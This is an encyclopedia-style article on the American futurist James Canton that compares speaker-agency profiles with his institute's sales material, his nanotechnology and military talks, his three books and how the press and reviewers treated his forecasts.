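# James Canton: career, books and forecasts of an American futurist

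## Canton's career as his profiles tell it

James Canton is an American futurist who founded the Institute for Global Futures (IGF) in San Francisco in 1990 and heads it. Futurists study trends and describe possible or likely futures. Canton sells his work mostly to large companies and trade associations, which hire him to speak at their meetings and sometimes to do research or give advice. He has also written three books and advised government bodies. Goodreads, the book-review site, merges him with another James Canton, a British nature writer at the University of Essex.

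Most published information about Canton's career originates with him. His firm even supplies an introduction for hosts to read before he comes on stage, the Institute for Global Futures' *Keynote Introduction for Dr. James Canton*. Speakers' agencies and publishers use versions of the same material, and the copying is visible in repeated errors and outdated wording. The agency biography WWSG's *James Canton, Ph.D* (2012) lists "Proctor & Gamble" among his clients, a misspelling that also appears in the firm's own biography, the Institute for Global Futures' *James Canton, Ph.D*, and in the Lifeboat Foundation's *Dr. James “Jayme” Canton*. WWSG's text dates from June 2012 but includes praise for the faculty of "this first year" at Singularity University, whose first year was 2009. The same sentence appears on Lifeboat's page, which also lists a book Canton published in 2015.

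The figures change as profiles reuse the same text. The Harry Walker Agency's *James Canton* credits him with advising over 100 companies, while eSpeakers' *James Canton*, in nearly the same words, puts the number at over 250. Premiere Speakers Bureau's *Dr. James Canton* credits him with 25 years of forecasting in its first paragraph and more than 30 in its second. Because the profiles share text, ten that agree on a post he held are closer to one source than to ten independent ones.

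### From the 1970s to 1990

The earliest part of Canton's career is the least well sourced. Most of the dates come from an online encyclopedia entry on him that editors have since shortened. According to the earlier version, he worked with the writer Alvin Toffler in the 1970s, ran a Health Policy Council from 1976 to 1979, joined Apple in 1981 and received a doctorate in 1982 from the Union Institute, a private university in Ohio.

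Toffler was the best-known futurist of the period. His book *Future Shock* (1970) predicted information overload and a social upheaval that he likened to mental illness, according to strategy+business' *Alvin Toffler* (2006). His remedy was "anticipatory democracy", which roughly meant bringing ordinary citizens into decisions about the long-term future (Bezold, *Anticipatory Democracy and Aspirational Futures*, 2010). Toffler had a network of sympathisers to promote it. *1976* (2009), a blog history of futurism in Washington, describes the network writing to people after a convention there in the mid-1970s and then fading away. A young man interested in policy could therefore easily have worked with Toffler in those years. However, no known document shows that Canton did, and the speakers' agencies don't mention it, though they would have every reason to use such a famous name.

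Canton also left it out when Kelsey asked him what had led him to futurism. *A Collision Course with Ourselves*, the resulting interview, contains the fullest account Canton has given of his early career. It is undated, but Canton treats 2002 as the future and Sony's next PlayStation as about to appear, which puts it at around 2000. He described himself as a trained social scientist who had learned his real lessons in the marketplace. He said he had been a domestic policy adviser in the Carter administration and then had a think tank, the Health Policy Council, which tried to bring government and business together on health care. The old encyclopedia entry also mentions the council, but the interview adds only Canton's own word for it, and he named no colleagues, funders or publications.

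Canton told Kelsey that his doctoral work "was on systems" and said no more about it. His agencies and publishers print "Ph.D." after his name without saying who awarded it. No dissertation title or library record has surfaced, but that is a poor reason to doubt a degree from the early 1980s.

Accounts of when Canton joined Apple conflict. He told Kelsey that he "ended up at Apple Computer in 1979" and joined the Macintosh marketing and development team. He gave Rothacker the same year in *Charlotte Business Journal Interviews Dr. James Canton*, but said he was "helping design the first PC". The old encyclopedia entry gave 1981, which fits the product's history better. In 1979 the Macintosh was a small research project with nothing yet to market, and Apple did not start selling it until January 1984. "The first PC" doesn't fit 1979 either, since Apple had been selling the Apple II since 1977.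 Later in the Kelsey interview, Canton says he started at Apple 25 years earlier, which would be about 1975, a year before the company existed. The likeliest explanation is that he is loose with dates when he talks. No Apple document or colleague's recollection has turned up to settle the matter.

His rank at Apple is also unclear. He told Kelsey he was one of the first strategic planners in high technology companies. Hachette Book Group's *James Canton* describes him as an Apple executive, and Premiere puts "former Apple Executive" in its headline. The Harry Walker Agency offers a talk called "Lessons from Apple", based on his having worked "on the original Mac team". Yet the firm's longer biography does not mention Apple, and neither does WWSG's. The omission is odd because other agencies lead with the credential, although Canton may have decided at some point that it would help sell his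 talks.

Canton told Kelsey that after Apple he spent seven or eight years starting companies in artificial intelligence, telecommunications and computer peripherals, then worked in investment banking, and then advised investment and technology firms. He named none of the companies. If those figures are nearly exact, counting back from 1990 puts his departure from Apple in 1982 or 1983, even without allowing time for the banking and advising, so he would have left before the Macintosh went on sale. He could still have worked on it, but the dates suggest a short stay at Apple.

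The profiles agree more on why Canton became a futurist than on the chronology of his career. He told Rothacker that he "kind of stumbled into it." Nobody at the time was studying how people used computers, he said, and he thought someone should stand between the marketplace and the industry. He told Kelsey that most people then calling themselves futurists were academics and that few of them understood technology. He founded IGF to fill that gap, in 1990 according to every profile that gives a date.

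### What the Institute for Global Futures sells

The Institute for Global Futures (IGF) calls itself a think tank, but its *About IGF* describes a commercial business that mainly sells keynotes, strategy consulting and research. The keynotes are paid speeches that set the theme of a conference. Canton gives them himself and customises them for each event. The consulting includes assessments of a client's new products or ventures, and the research consists of white papers and reports on trends that may affect the client's market. Clients pay by the project or on a retainer.

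Canton distinguishes his work from academic futurism. He told Kelsey that he and his colleagues were "much more enterprise futurists than we are academic futurists", more interested in technology's effect on customers and industries than on society and culture. The Institute for Global Futures' *Frequently Asked Questions* page defines a futurist as someone who uses "various tools and strategies to analyze trends about the future", then adds that many people who call themselves futurists are "clueless". Its last answer, on what the firm thinks about the future, promises good things to those who learn to adapt and ends: "The rest of you are toast. Hire us." The line is a joke, but it is typical of how the firm sells its services, by stressing the urgency of adapting and offering Canton's help.

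IGF calls its method "Mapping the Future". Its FAQ describes this as a "unique proprietary Systems-Approach" that underlies all of its work. *About IGF* lists it as one service among several, an interactive planning exercise meant to show a client's leaders where their company stands and where it is heading. The Harry Walker Agency uses the phrase in the title of a keynote. Canton came closest to describing a procedure when he told Kelsey that his firm does trend analysis, primary research and focus groups, and works out scenarios for how a new technology will affect customers. These are ordinary tools of market research and scenario planning, and a reasonable forecaster might well use them. But IGF does not explain how it combines them, including how it selects trends, weighs one against another, or assigns a year or a probability to an outcome. Outsiders therefore can't rerun the method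 and can judge it only by its forecasts.

Most profiles of Canton name IBM, BP, Intel, Philips, General Electric, Hewlett Packard, Boeing, FedEx and Procter & Gamble as clients; the Harry Walker Agency and eSpeakers list Tata instead of BP. The Institute for Global Futures' *Clients* page claims "over 100 clients" but lists about 300 names. BP, Boeing, Procter & Gamble and Tata are not among them, perhaps because much of the list is old. It still includes Bell Atlantic and Arthur Andersen. Many of the entries are trade bodies, which need speakers for their annual conferences, such as the Snack Food Association, the National Ski Areas Association, Battery Council International and the International Association of Refrigerated Warehouses.

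The same page carries more than forty testimonials, many from senior people, and nearly all of them thank Canton for a talk. MasterCard's chief executive wrote that the presentation energised the discussion groups that followed it. A Wells Fargo executive said that Canton, unlike most futurists, made highly technical ideas seem simple. A trade association thanked him for walking its show floor beforehand to learn about its members' products. Only a few describe anything like continuing advice. The clearest is from a senior vice president at Fujitsu Interactive, who credited Canton's insight with "an important role in the formation of our business strategy". The letters are good evidence that Canton is a capable and well-prepared speaker, but they show little about whether his forecasts came true, because clients write such letters within weeks of the event.

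The Institute for Global Futures (IGF) makes larger claims for its engineering. On its *Technical Applications* page, it says its team has direct experience of 25 technologies, including chip design, facial recognition, acoustic sensors and voice recognition. Its sample cases include predictive analytics for a defence client and, for a client in process control, fault recovery using "swarming expert systems embedded in neural network frameworks". Such work needs many specialists, but the page names neither the clients nor the engineers and gives no dates or results. Canton is the only member of the firm named on its service pages. IGF may use subcontractors, or staff it does not name. The size of its staff, its contracts and the data behind its forecasts are not public, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the business is consulting and how much is Canton's speeches.

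### The same posts in different words

Besides running IGF, Canton has held several part-time posts at universities, laboratories and companies. The profiles' accounts of these posts can be compared with one another and, in places, with an institution's own words. Four more profiles are useful for this comparison: Penguin Random House's *James Canton*; Coast to Coast AM's *James Canton*, from a radio show he has appeared on; AbeBooks' *James Canton*; and the introduction to an interview in a Brazilian business magazine, Mundo Corporativo's *Building tomorrow’s company* (2017).

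| Profile | Singularity University | Media Lab | Kellogg School of Management |
|---|---|---|---|
| WWSG | Co-chairman of the futures track | Adviser, "MIT's Media Lab, Europe" | Senior fellow, Center for Research in Innovation |
| Premiere Speakers Bureau | Founding advisory board | Adviser, "MIT's Media Lab, Europe" | Senior fellow, Center for Research in Innovation |
| Hachette Book Group | Founding board member | No mention | No mention |
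| AbeBooks | Founding co-chairman, futures and forecasting | Adviser, "MIT's Media Lab, Europe" | Fellow, "KIN" |
| Penguin Random House | No mention | Advisory board, "MIT's Media Lab" | Fellow, Knowledge and Innovation Network |
| Coast to Coast AM | No mention | Adviser, "MIT's Media Lab, Europe" | Senior fellow, Center for Research in Technology & Innovation |
| Harry Walker Agency | "Academic" appointment | "Academic" appointment, Europe | "Academic" appointment |

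Singularity University was a private venture that taught fast-moving technologies to entrepreneurs and executives. It held its courses at NASA's Ames Research Center in California, which is what "at NASA" refers to in the profiles. *Singularity University?* (2009), a blog post, reproduces the lists on the university's website that July. Canton appears under "Faculty & Advisors" with his IGF title, among more than eighty people. He is not in the "Founders' Circle", but that list was for people who had put up the start-up money, and someone could have sat on a founding board without contributing money. Futures Studies & Forecasting was one of the ten tracks, but the faculty list mostly gives people's outside jobs, so it would not have shown who chaired each track.

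The university's own page confirms that Canton was an adviser in the first year. The co-chairmanship is consistent with that and appears in the oldest wording. "Founding board member" has the least support and seems to be "founding advisory board" with a word dropped. He doesn't seem to have stayed long. By 2013 Wikipedia's *Singularity University* listed the futures track under the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the forecaster Paul Saffo. IGF's stage introduction puts the post in the past tense, which is more careful than WWSG's wording in 2012.

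Canton was an adviser to Media Lab Europe in Dublin, which the Irish government and MIT launched in 2000. An early MIT News announcement called it the Media Lab's first "independent center" away from its home in Cambridge, Massachusetts. *Media Lab Europe closes its doors*, also from MIT News, reported that it grew to nearly 100 people, ran short of money and closed in February 2005. Most profiles of Canton keep "Europe" in the name, but Penguin Random House left it out, and Mundo Corporativo said he had advised the Massachusetts laboratory itself. A reader of either would credit him with a role at the better-known institution. His firm's own wording, "the MIT Media Lab Advisory Board in Europe", is clumsy but says where the board was.

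The profiles give three names for Canton's fellowship at the Kellogg School of Management, Northwestern University's business school near Chicago. There are four if AbeBooks' "KIN" stands for something other than the Knowledge and Innovation Network. Each profile lists only one Kellogg post, so the names probably refer to the same affiliation. No page from the school has been found to confirm the right name or the years. WWSG listed him as a current senior fellow in 2012, and IGF now says he "has served" as one.

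The Harry Walker Agency and eSpeakers list all three posts as academic appointments, along with one at the Potomac Institute, a policy think tank near Washington. That overstates at least the Dublin role, which IGF itself describes as a seat on an advisory board. IGF also lists Motorola's Visionary Advisory Board and the international advisory council of Singapore's Economic Development Board, and WWSG adds the Corporate Eco Forum, a business group concerned with sustainability. Companies and governments appoint such boards to hear outside opinions a few times a year. The profiles give no dates for any of these seats.

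## Government advice, military talks and views on AI

The Harry Walker Agency says Canton has "advised three White House Administrations", but it doesn't name the presidents, give any years or describe the advice. In 2017 Mundo Corporativo, which the accounting firm Deloitte publishes in Brazil, made the stronger claim that he had counselled "three former Presidents of the United States". Its interviewer repeated the claim and asked what he would say to Donald Trump. Canton replied that Trump should focus on giving every citizen technology and education. In the printed interview, he didn't correct the claim or mention the three former presidents.

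Advising an administration is a much weaker claim than advising a president, which implies that the president personally listens to the advice. An administration includes thousands of officials, so an outsider who helps one science agency plan a workshop has, loosely speaking, advised it. The magazine may simply have misread the agency's phrase.

*Mad Scientist 2017* (2017), the speaker booklet from the Army's Training and Doctrine Command (TRADOC) for a 2017 conference, reprints the agency's biography, including the original wording of the sentence about three administrations and the slip "has held a academic appointments". Conference organisers usually print what speakers send them, so the booklet is not evidence that anyone in government checked the claim.

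The Carter post that Canton mentioned to Kelsey could account for one of the three administrations. His nanotechnology work brought him into contact with officials under George W. Bush. The third could be Bill Clinton's, but that is a guess based on Clinton's creation of the National Nanotechnology Initiative, the federal research programme that Canton later dealt with. The Harry Walker Agency also lists him as an adviser to the National Science and Technology Council and to the Departments of State, Defense, and Health and Human Services, again without dates, offices or projects.

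### Nanotechnology and convergence

Canton's government work is easiest to trace between 2001 and 2003, when it concerned nanotechnology, the engineering of materials and devices at the scale of atoms and molecules. In December 2001 the National Science Foundation, a federal agency that funds research, held a workshop on combining nanotechnology with biotechnology, information technology and cognitive science, which supporters called "NBIC". Frauenheim (2002), in *When brains meet computer brawn*, described Canton as a futurist who had helped organise the workshop, a larger role than giving a talk. This description comes from a CNET reporter rather than a speakers' agency, though the reporter may well have heard it from Canton.

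The workshop led to a 405-page report consisting mostly of participants' papers, including Canton's. Its editors, Mihail Roco and William Bainbridge of the National Science Foundation, thought that direct links between minds and machines might arrive within 20 years. They suggested that the century could end in world peace, with humanity resembling a single interconnected brain. Canton made a more commercial case, telling Frauenheim that the four technologies together would create an "entirely different economy" and make "the Internet seem small". He said the United States risked losing its technological lead if it did not coordinate research across all four. He wanted political leaders to make convergence a national initiative, as they had done with nanotechnology, which was then receiving $604 million a year in federal money.

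Canton was still campaigning for this the following winter. In *Scientists of Very Small Draw Disciplines Together*, a New York Times report from a February meeting in Los Angeles (apparently in 2003), Feder cited him as saying that supporters planned to ask the Bush administration for hundreds of millions of dollars a year. Feder called him a technology consultant involved in the effort through the National Science Foundation. Canton was therefore among those lobbying the administration for a research programme. He could fairly call that advising it, but most readers would take "White House adviser" to mean someone the White House had asked for advice.

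In *Designing The Future*, Canton made a sweeping case for convergence, arguing that no earlier civilisation had had such an opportunity to enhance human performance and that the four technologies could also transform society, economics and human evolution. In his contribution to the workshop report, he attacked "the tyranny of reductionism" and said that a "more holistic convergent model" was starting to replace it. The case for closer cooperation between fields is sensible, but it is a big step from there to a change in human evolution. Feder described nanotechnology researchers who hoped to learn from living tissue how to assemble vast numbers of tiny pollution sensors or solar cells, and bioengineers who wanted artificial nanostructures as scaffolds for injured organs. These researchers need one another's knowledge but often don't share a vocabulary.

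*Carried Away with Convergence*, a summer 2003 editorial in The New Atlantis, a journal sceptical of such promises, quoted the line about reductionism in a scathing review of the report. The editors complained that the contributors paid only lip service to ethics and were too quick to assume that technology would improve people's lives. They wrote that the only real danger the contributors could imagine was that nobody would carry out the report's recommendations. This criticism is a little unfair to the report, which did accept that the ethics needed debate, as Frauenheim noted. It fits Canton's own comments better, since the danger he raised with Frauenheim was that America might fall behind.

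### The advisory role of 2003

According to one version of Canton's biography, he was appointed in 2003 as a nanotechnology adviser to the National Science and Technology Council, a cabinet-level body that coordinates research across federal agencies. The source given is a government workshop report from the Nanoscale Science, Engineering, and Technology (NSET) Subcommittee, the interagency group that runs the National Nanotechnology Initiative. However, the report records a lesser role than an appointed adviser.

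The subcommittee held the workshop in Arlington, Virginia, on 3–5 December 2003, to discuss how nanotechnology might affect society. Canton, one of more than 120 people on its list of participants and contributors, contributed to two panels. The panel on productivity and equity had 20 other contributors, including the economists Brad DeLong and Robin Hanson, and the panel on future social scenarios had 12. The organisers limited each presentation to five minutes and two slides.

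The list identifies two people as "PCAST representative", referring to the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, through which the president gets advice from the private sector. Canton's entry gives only the Institute for Global Futures. He may have held a separate appointment, but this document is not evidence of one. "Adviser" is still defensible in a loose sense, because the NSET Subcommittee called the workshop to collect outside opinions for its long-range planning. The subcommittee also stated that the resulting report did not represent government policy.

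PCAST's *The National Nanotechnology Initiative at Five Years* (2005) does not list Canton among the members of the president's council. The council also consulted a technical group on nanotechnology, which had 35 members according to Semiconductor Digest's *Nano's path to the White House paved with experts and acronyms* (2003). The article names only a few of them, so it does not show whether Canton belonged to the group.

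Participants in the Arlington workshop were more cautious than Canton. They disagreed about whether anyone could predict advances in nanotechnology or their effects on society. The NSET Subcommittee also listed as unknown how much of those effects would come from nanotechnology itself and how much from its convergence with other technologies, a question Canton had treated as settled for at least a year.

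### The Air Force interview

Canton later spoke to military audiences about convergence. Paone's *Technology convergence could prevent war, futurist says* reports an hour-long interview that Canton gave shortly before he was due to address an Air Force symposium in Connecticut. The article has no year, but it names General Norton Schwartz as the Air Force's chief of staff, which puts the symposium between 2008 and 2011, most likely in 2009.

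Canton argued that the four NBIC technologies and two others ("nano, bio, IT, neuro, quantum and robotics") would form a "super-intelligence" as they advanced together. The United States would build such systems faster and better than other nations, and the systems' power would deter any potential enemy. He called this "a new MAD for the 21st century". MAD, or mutually assured destruction, is the Cold War idea that neither side will launch a nuclear first strike if the other can still destroy it in return. Rational states would therefore see that war between them was futile, and their economic ties would also discourage it. Terrorists and other non-state groups would remain a threat, and Canton expected governments, even ones that were not allies, to use the new technologies together against them.

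The convergence report had also described peace as a possible result of new technology, but through drawing people together. Canton's version depends on fear, and the comparison with nuclear weapons is weaker than it looks, because mutual destruction needs two sides that can each destroy the other. Canton described a world in which America is ahead, so only its rivals have anything to fear. Those rivals would have good reason to catch up, and he accepted that a new arms race was already under way. They might even have a reason to attack before the gap widened.

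If they did catch up, the comparison would fit better, but it would still have another problem. Everyone knows what a nuclear weapon does, whereas a government can't easily show what an intelligent military system can do without helping its enemies counter it. Each side might therefore underrate the other's systems or overrate its own. Canton sensibly limited his claim to rational states, but rational leaders can still go to war if they misjudge who would win.

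Nuclear weapons have not stopped the states that have them from invading states that don't. Russia traded heavily with Europe but still launched a full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, which is hard to reconcile with Canton's view, as paraphrased by Paone, that states would see the futility of such wars "in the near future". Canton could answer that the converged systems he had in mind don't exist yet. But he gave no year for their arrival and no test for whether they had arrived, so the prediction is almost impossible to check.

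He was just as confident about robots. He said the move from partly to fully autonomous machines would be "a real sea change" and would start a great debate "because of the Terminator model", but he didn't think people should be alarmed. Robots did not need to be as intelligent as humans, he said, "and we don't want them to be". He expected them to be able to sense, analyse, authenticate and engage, but believed humans would always be able to check their power.

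Canton did not explain in the interview how humans would do so. His four verbs cover everything from noticing a target to firing at it. People could set limits for such a robot in advance, or supervise it and keep a veto. But a veto takes time, and elsewhere in the interview Canton wanted artificial intelligence (AI) to offer options "faster than the human being can". If speed is the advantage, each pause for human approval reduces it, and an arms race favours the side that pauses less.

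It is also odd that Canton predicted a super-intelligence and then reassured people that robots would be less intelligent than humans. Perhaps he meant that the network would be super-intelligent and the robots would be its simpler tools. In that case, his reassurance applied only to the robots, and people would still need to be able to check the network.

The interview's practical advice is easier to accept. Canton told Paone that "an avalanche of data" would not help analysts or soldiers, who needed software to pick out the information they could act on. He thought the Air Force should look for ideas outside the military, in video games, health care and finance.

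### Talks to the Army

The Army has invited Canton to speak at least twice through its Mad Scientist Initiative, which brings in outsiders to discuss future warfare. The first time was at a conference on robotics, AI and autonomy at the Georgia Tech Research Institute in Atlanta. TRADOC's agenda, *Mad Scientist 2017* (2017), lists his hour-long talk, "Convergence of future technology", in the first full slot on the second day, 8 March. The Army posted a recording of the talk in TRADOC's *Mad Scientist GTI Conference 2017* (2017), a playlist of the conference's sessions.

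Canton's undated slides, *Convergence 2030-2050*, probably belong to this talk, since the conference was about warfare in the same two decades. One slide refers to "5 Game Changing Technologies", but he had told the Air Force about six. He may just have regrouped them, since in his interview with Mundo Corporativo that year he counted robotics as part of information technology, which leaves five.

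Much of the deck would have suited a business conference. It has slides on cloud services, "Innovation Darwinism" and the genetics of nutrition, and one of them carries a 2008 copyright notice. The military slides have titles such as "Defense Bots" and "NeuroWars". Canton also warned of "RogueTech", meaning fast, networked threats that tend to appear without warning, and of "Weaponized Data", meaning fake news and other ways of manipulating what people believe. He now put preventing war under the heading "Strategic Influence", with no mention of the new MAD. His old worry about falling behind reappears as "Global Risk—Not Innovating Fast". Most slides consist of a title and a few words, so they show which subjects he picked for the Army but very little of his reasoning.

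Two years later he had a more prominent place, with TRADOC's *Mad Scientist Conference* (2019) listing him as keynote speaker on 24 April 2019 at the University of Texas at Austin. He had 45 minutes straight after the welcoming remarks, but the agenda gives no title for his talk. Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, followed him with a session on AI and future warfare.

The guest list was so broad that an invitation showed only that the Army wanted to hear a speaker's ideas, not that the speaker was an official adviser. The second invitation suggests that Canton's first talk was well received, as his talks to corporate clients generally are. The agendas do not show whether either talk affected Army planning.

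### Machines that think

Another slide in the Mad Scientist deck is headed "Smart Machines Threat", in contrast to Canton's assurance to the Air Force that nobody need be alarmed. The change is clearer in a public talk he gave at TEDxMarin, a volunteer-run conference held under licence from TED in Marin County, north of San Francisco. According to the summary in TEDxMarin's *Machines That Think*, the talk covers "the good, bad and scary" of AI and what happens "if we do nothing to control machines that can think". The talk is undated but probably comes from 2015 or later, because the organisers' biography of Canton includes his 2015 book. The Harry Walker Agency offers a keynote with almost the same title, and its description includes a warning that AI may become smarter than humans sooner than people think.

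Canton treated human control as certain in the Air Force interview, but in the later summary it depends on people taking action. The two positions are compatible if he meant all along that people would stay in charge provided they prepared for it, but then "always" was too strong a word. The kind of preparation also matters a great deal. It could be a law, a technical safeguard or a decision not to build certain machines, and the summary doesn't specify which.

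The audiences may explain some of the difference. Air Force officers were going to buy and operate autonomous systems, so a speaker had good reason to reassure them, while people who come to hear about the "scary" side of AI expect to be a little frightened.

Canton has mostly presented AI to business audiences as something to adopt. The Harry Walker Agency's description of the keynote stresses new jobs and new ways for companies to compete. In 2017 he told Mundo Corporativo that "we will learn what fits where" in answer to his own question of whether AI would replace jobs or improve them, although he expected abrupt changes on the way. This is a relaxed view of a technology that he elsewhere calls a threat. That warning is also hard to reconcile with his most constant advice, that companies and countries are moving too slowly, because controlling machines that can think might well require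 some of them to slow down.

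## Books, press coverage and reputation

In all three of his books, Canton advises readers to move faster. *Technofutures* is about technology in business, *The Extreme Future* also covers energy, climate and world politics, and *Future Smart* is about how to prepare for the future.

### The three books

Hay House, a Californian publisher best known for self-help, published Canton's *Technofutures* in 1999 as a 285-page hardback. Lists of his work often date the book to 2004, when Next Millennium Press brought out an edition. Judging by its synopsis, the book suits a self-help publisher. Canton (1999) set out to explain technologies that were changing the rules of business and careers, and to suggest how readers could improve their productivity and their lives.

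That December a business magazine interviewed him (Smith's *Brave Cool World*, 1999). Canton said that by "knowledge-based digital technology" he meant all the things people were then discussing as e-business, such as warehouses of customer data and private online markets. A few years later PeopleSoft's *Dr. Canton Interviewed by People Soft*, a paper on personnel management, cited the 1999 edition and concluded that his predictions, like those of many others, "could easily become day-to-day reality".

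Canton (2006), in *The Extreme Future*, took on the whole world. He argued that change was becoming faster and more dangerous, but that people could still influence it if they planned far enough ahead. His firm advertises the book, in Institute for Global Futures' *The Extreme Future*, with the claim that every forecasting book from before the attacks of 11 September 2001 is obsolete. That would include the original *Technofutures*, which had come out again only two years earlier. The same page lists the book's ten trends:

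1. Energy: life after oil, and alternatives such as hydrogen.
2. The "Innovation Economy": free trade, technology and democracy transforming the world economy.
3. The workforce: American workers becoming more multicultural, more female and more Hispanic.
4. Longevity medicine: longer and healthier lives through genomics and other new technologies.
5. "Weird Science": everything from teleportation to multiple universes.
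6. Security: threats from hackers, terrorists and mind control.
7. Globalisation: the rise of China and India, and clashes between cultures.
8. Climate change: warming, pollution and threats to biodiversity.
9. The individual: pressure on human rights from governments, institutions and ideologies.
10. America: its power, and its "destiny" to champion democracy and free markets.

Several of the book's ten trends are subjects rather than trends. Unlike the changing workforce, "the future of America" has no direction that someone could check later. The book gives each of the ten a chapter and adds one on China.

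Canton breaks up the book's argument with invented headlines and short scenes from the future. In a 2009 review for the newspaper Dawn, reposted as SalaamOne's *Extreme Future*, Ayesha Hoda mentioned an imagined 2012 advertisement for anti-terror insurance and an auction of workers in a world short of talent. Dave Blanchard, in IndustryWeek's *The Future Isn't What It Used To Be*, found lists on almost every page. One gives the top jobs of 2030, including climate-change forecaster and poet. According to SciTech Book News, as quoted by the Institute for Global Futures, Canton was writing mainly for corporate executives.

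Canton's *Future Smart* (2015) contains 400 pages of forecasts, and Da Capo Press issued a paperback in 2016. The publisher's description addresses "every person, company, and government" and warns that the unprepared face a rough 30 years. The book's summary predicts more than a billion new middle-class consumers, medicine that rebuilds the body, and wars over climate change. It also predicts that smart machines will design, manage and service 40 per cent of the world's businesses without humans, but gives no date.

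Being "future smart" means spotting important trends early and acting on them. According to getAbstract's summary of *Future Smart*, Canton tells people to learn to code, develop adaptable skills, and make their own predictions as futurists do. He also tells them to leave their "past-focused bubble", because looking back gives a false view of what is coming. That advice is hard to follow, since a trend is a pattern in past events. Perhaps he only means that people shouldn't expect next year to look like last year. That would be sound, but readers would still need a way to tell which trends will continue.

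His advice to particular audiences is more modest. In *Prepare for the Future Using Predictive Awareness*, a video for accountants, Canton presented predictive awareness as a way to find new services to sell. In an interview with a speakers' agency, *Future Technology Trends with Dr. James Canton*, he suggested that businesses ask their customers how their market would change in the next one to three years, which any firm could do without a theory of the future. He added "adapt or die", much the same message as his firm's joke about toast.

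### What reviewers thought

The most useful short review of Canton's work is Publishers Weekly's review of *The Extreme Future* (2006). The reviewer, who repeated that Canton had studied under Toffler, found none of the individual trends surprising but saw merit in the book's attention to convergence, meaning how energy shortages, globalisation and the war on terror would affect one another. The reviewer found hydrogen-based energy systems by 2040 believable, but not drugs that would stop people thinking antigovernment thoughts. The reviewer thought Canton's real goal was to get Americans to take a more active part in shaping the century, and that his scenarios were meant to start debates.

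That is a generous way to judge a forecaster, because a scenario can start a good debate and still be wrong. It also fits poorly with the description of Canton by his publisher, Penguin Random House, as "known for his accurate and bold forecasts". Penguin Random House quotes the Publishers Weekly review on its page for the book but cuts the sentences about unbelievable scenarios and about prediction not being the goal. An ellipsis marks the cut, but a customer would see only praise. Canton's own firm prints the full review.

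The publisher's page also carries five endorsements, which, unlike reviews, the publisher selects. Patricia Aburdene, co-author of *Megatrends 2000*, wrote one. Two others came from executives at Philips and Motorola, who may have been sincere but already had ties to Canton through their companies. His profiles list Philips as a client, and Motorola had him on an advisory board.

The Institute for Global Futures lists several kinds of coverage under the heading "Editorial Book Reviews". Some entries are reviews, including one from Booklist, which called the book "important and fascinating". Others are news stories that quote Canton on the mortgage business or the birth of the 300 millionth American but don't assess the book. The institute also says that a forum of the Society for Information Management named the book one of 30 that every IT leader must read in 2008.

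Blanchard enjoyed the book more than Publishers Weekly did but was also harder on it. He found it almost impossible to put down, and thought it a useful wake-up call for people who expected big changes to take decades. But he called the tone "alarmist" and said that Canton's political musings sometimes crossed into "outright fear-mongering", citing his claim that democracy was at risk because the world was running out of energy. Booklist thought Canton optimistic. Both descriptions fit. Canton lists ten threats that could "kill America's future", from religious fundamentalism to poor schools, which give readers a reason to want his advice, and then says that people who prepare will do well.

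Hoda found some predictions believable and others "a little absurd, at least in the present". She noticed that Canton said what was likely to happen without judging the ethics of human enhancement, a point close to The New Atlantis' complaint about the convergence report. Overall she trusted him, partly because of his professional experience. Her review calls him an adviser to three US presidents, the inflated version of the White House claim that Mundo Corporativo also used eight years later.

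Fewer reviews of *Future Smart* are available. getAbstract, which summarises business books for managers, rated it 7. Its reviewer complained of occasional jargon but thought Canton good at "rattling preconceptions", and found that his worries about the ethics of radical change showed through the "pep talk". Choice, a magazine that reviews books for academic libraries, covered it in August 2016, according to a bookseller's listing, but the text of that review has not been found.

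### "Digital Guru", "Dr. Future" and The Economist

Three compliments recur in Canton's profiles. According to the Harry Walker Agency, CNN named him "the Digital Guru", Yahoo named him "Dr. Future", and The Economist recognises him as one of the leading global futurists. Hachette Book Group repeats the CNN and Economist claims, and PR Newswire's *James Canton, Ph.D. Releases FUTURE SMART* repeats the Economist claim.

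No CNN broadcast or article using "Digital Guru" has turned up, nor has a Yahoo page using "Dr. Future". CNN does seem to have interviewed Canton, since his firm quotes CNN's coverage of his views on medicine, and a presenter could have used the nickname on air without leaving a written record. Still, the word "named" suggests an award, when the nickname may have been part of a friendly introduction.

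The nicknames spread because other people copy them. SXSW, the Texas festival, printed both next to a notice that participants write their own descriptions. Saenz repeated the CNN nickname in *Interview with Future Guru James Canton*, and getAbstract repeated it too. The SXSW text also credits Successful Meetings Magazine with calling him one of the century's top presenters, whereas A-Speakers says only that he was "named among" them, without giving the source.

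The one Economist article found that mentions Canton is unflattering. Published around the end of 2007 and reproduced in a 2008 blog post, *O canto do cisne*, it argues that the time for grand prophecy is over. It cites Canton as one of the "hold-outs prophesying at the planetary level", then says that the best advice for new futurists is to "think small". Giberson's *What Will Futurists Do in the Future?* attributes the article to The Economist and summarises its other advice, which includes thinking short-term, admitting uncertainty and getting embedded in a particular industry. Canton's paid talks, each tailored to one industry, are closer to this advice than *The Extreme Future* is.

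The article is some evidence that Canton was prominent, since a magazine is unlikely to choose an unknown as its example, but it does not contain the recognition that his profiles describe. His firm's press list, the Institute for Global Futures' *Welcome to the Future*, includes an Economist.com profile of his forecasts for 2009, which may be the source of that recognition. The original of that profile has not been found either.

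### How the press uses him

Journalists mostly go to Canton for a lively account of the future, usually in an interview. KERA's *The Extreme Future* (2006) advertised a radio programme that gave him the full hour to discuss life extension, a self-aware internet and the future of energy. U.S. News & World Report's *Futurist James Canton Looks Ahead*, an e-mail interview, introduced him as "prescient". Saenz opened by observing that few people can reliably predict trends, then offered Canton's career as the reason to trust him, including his work advising the makers of *Surrogates*, a Bruce Willis science-fiction film. None of these introductions mentions an earlier forecast and how it turned out.

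Coast to Coast AM (2015) was just as uncritical when he appeared to discuss *Future Smart*. The programme's summary repeats his vision of robots cleaning homes and computers trading stock, although computers had already been trading stock for years. It also includes his view that some existing technology is so advanced that it "defies language", with the quantum-computer company D-Wave as the example.

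The clearest case of the press relaying Canton's forecasts came in December 2016, when Hospitality Net published a press release for the anniversary of the booking site Hotels.com. *Robobutlers, Morphing Hotels, Choosing Dreams And Longevity Spas* announced a study, made with Canton, of what hotels would be like by 2060, and invited readers to book a room. It predicted that guests would have robot butlers and self-assembling beds and could choose their dreams, and that hotels that changed shape by customer vote might be possible within 20 years.

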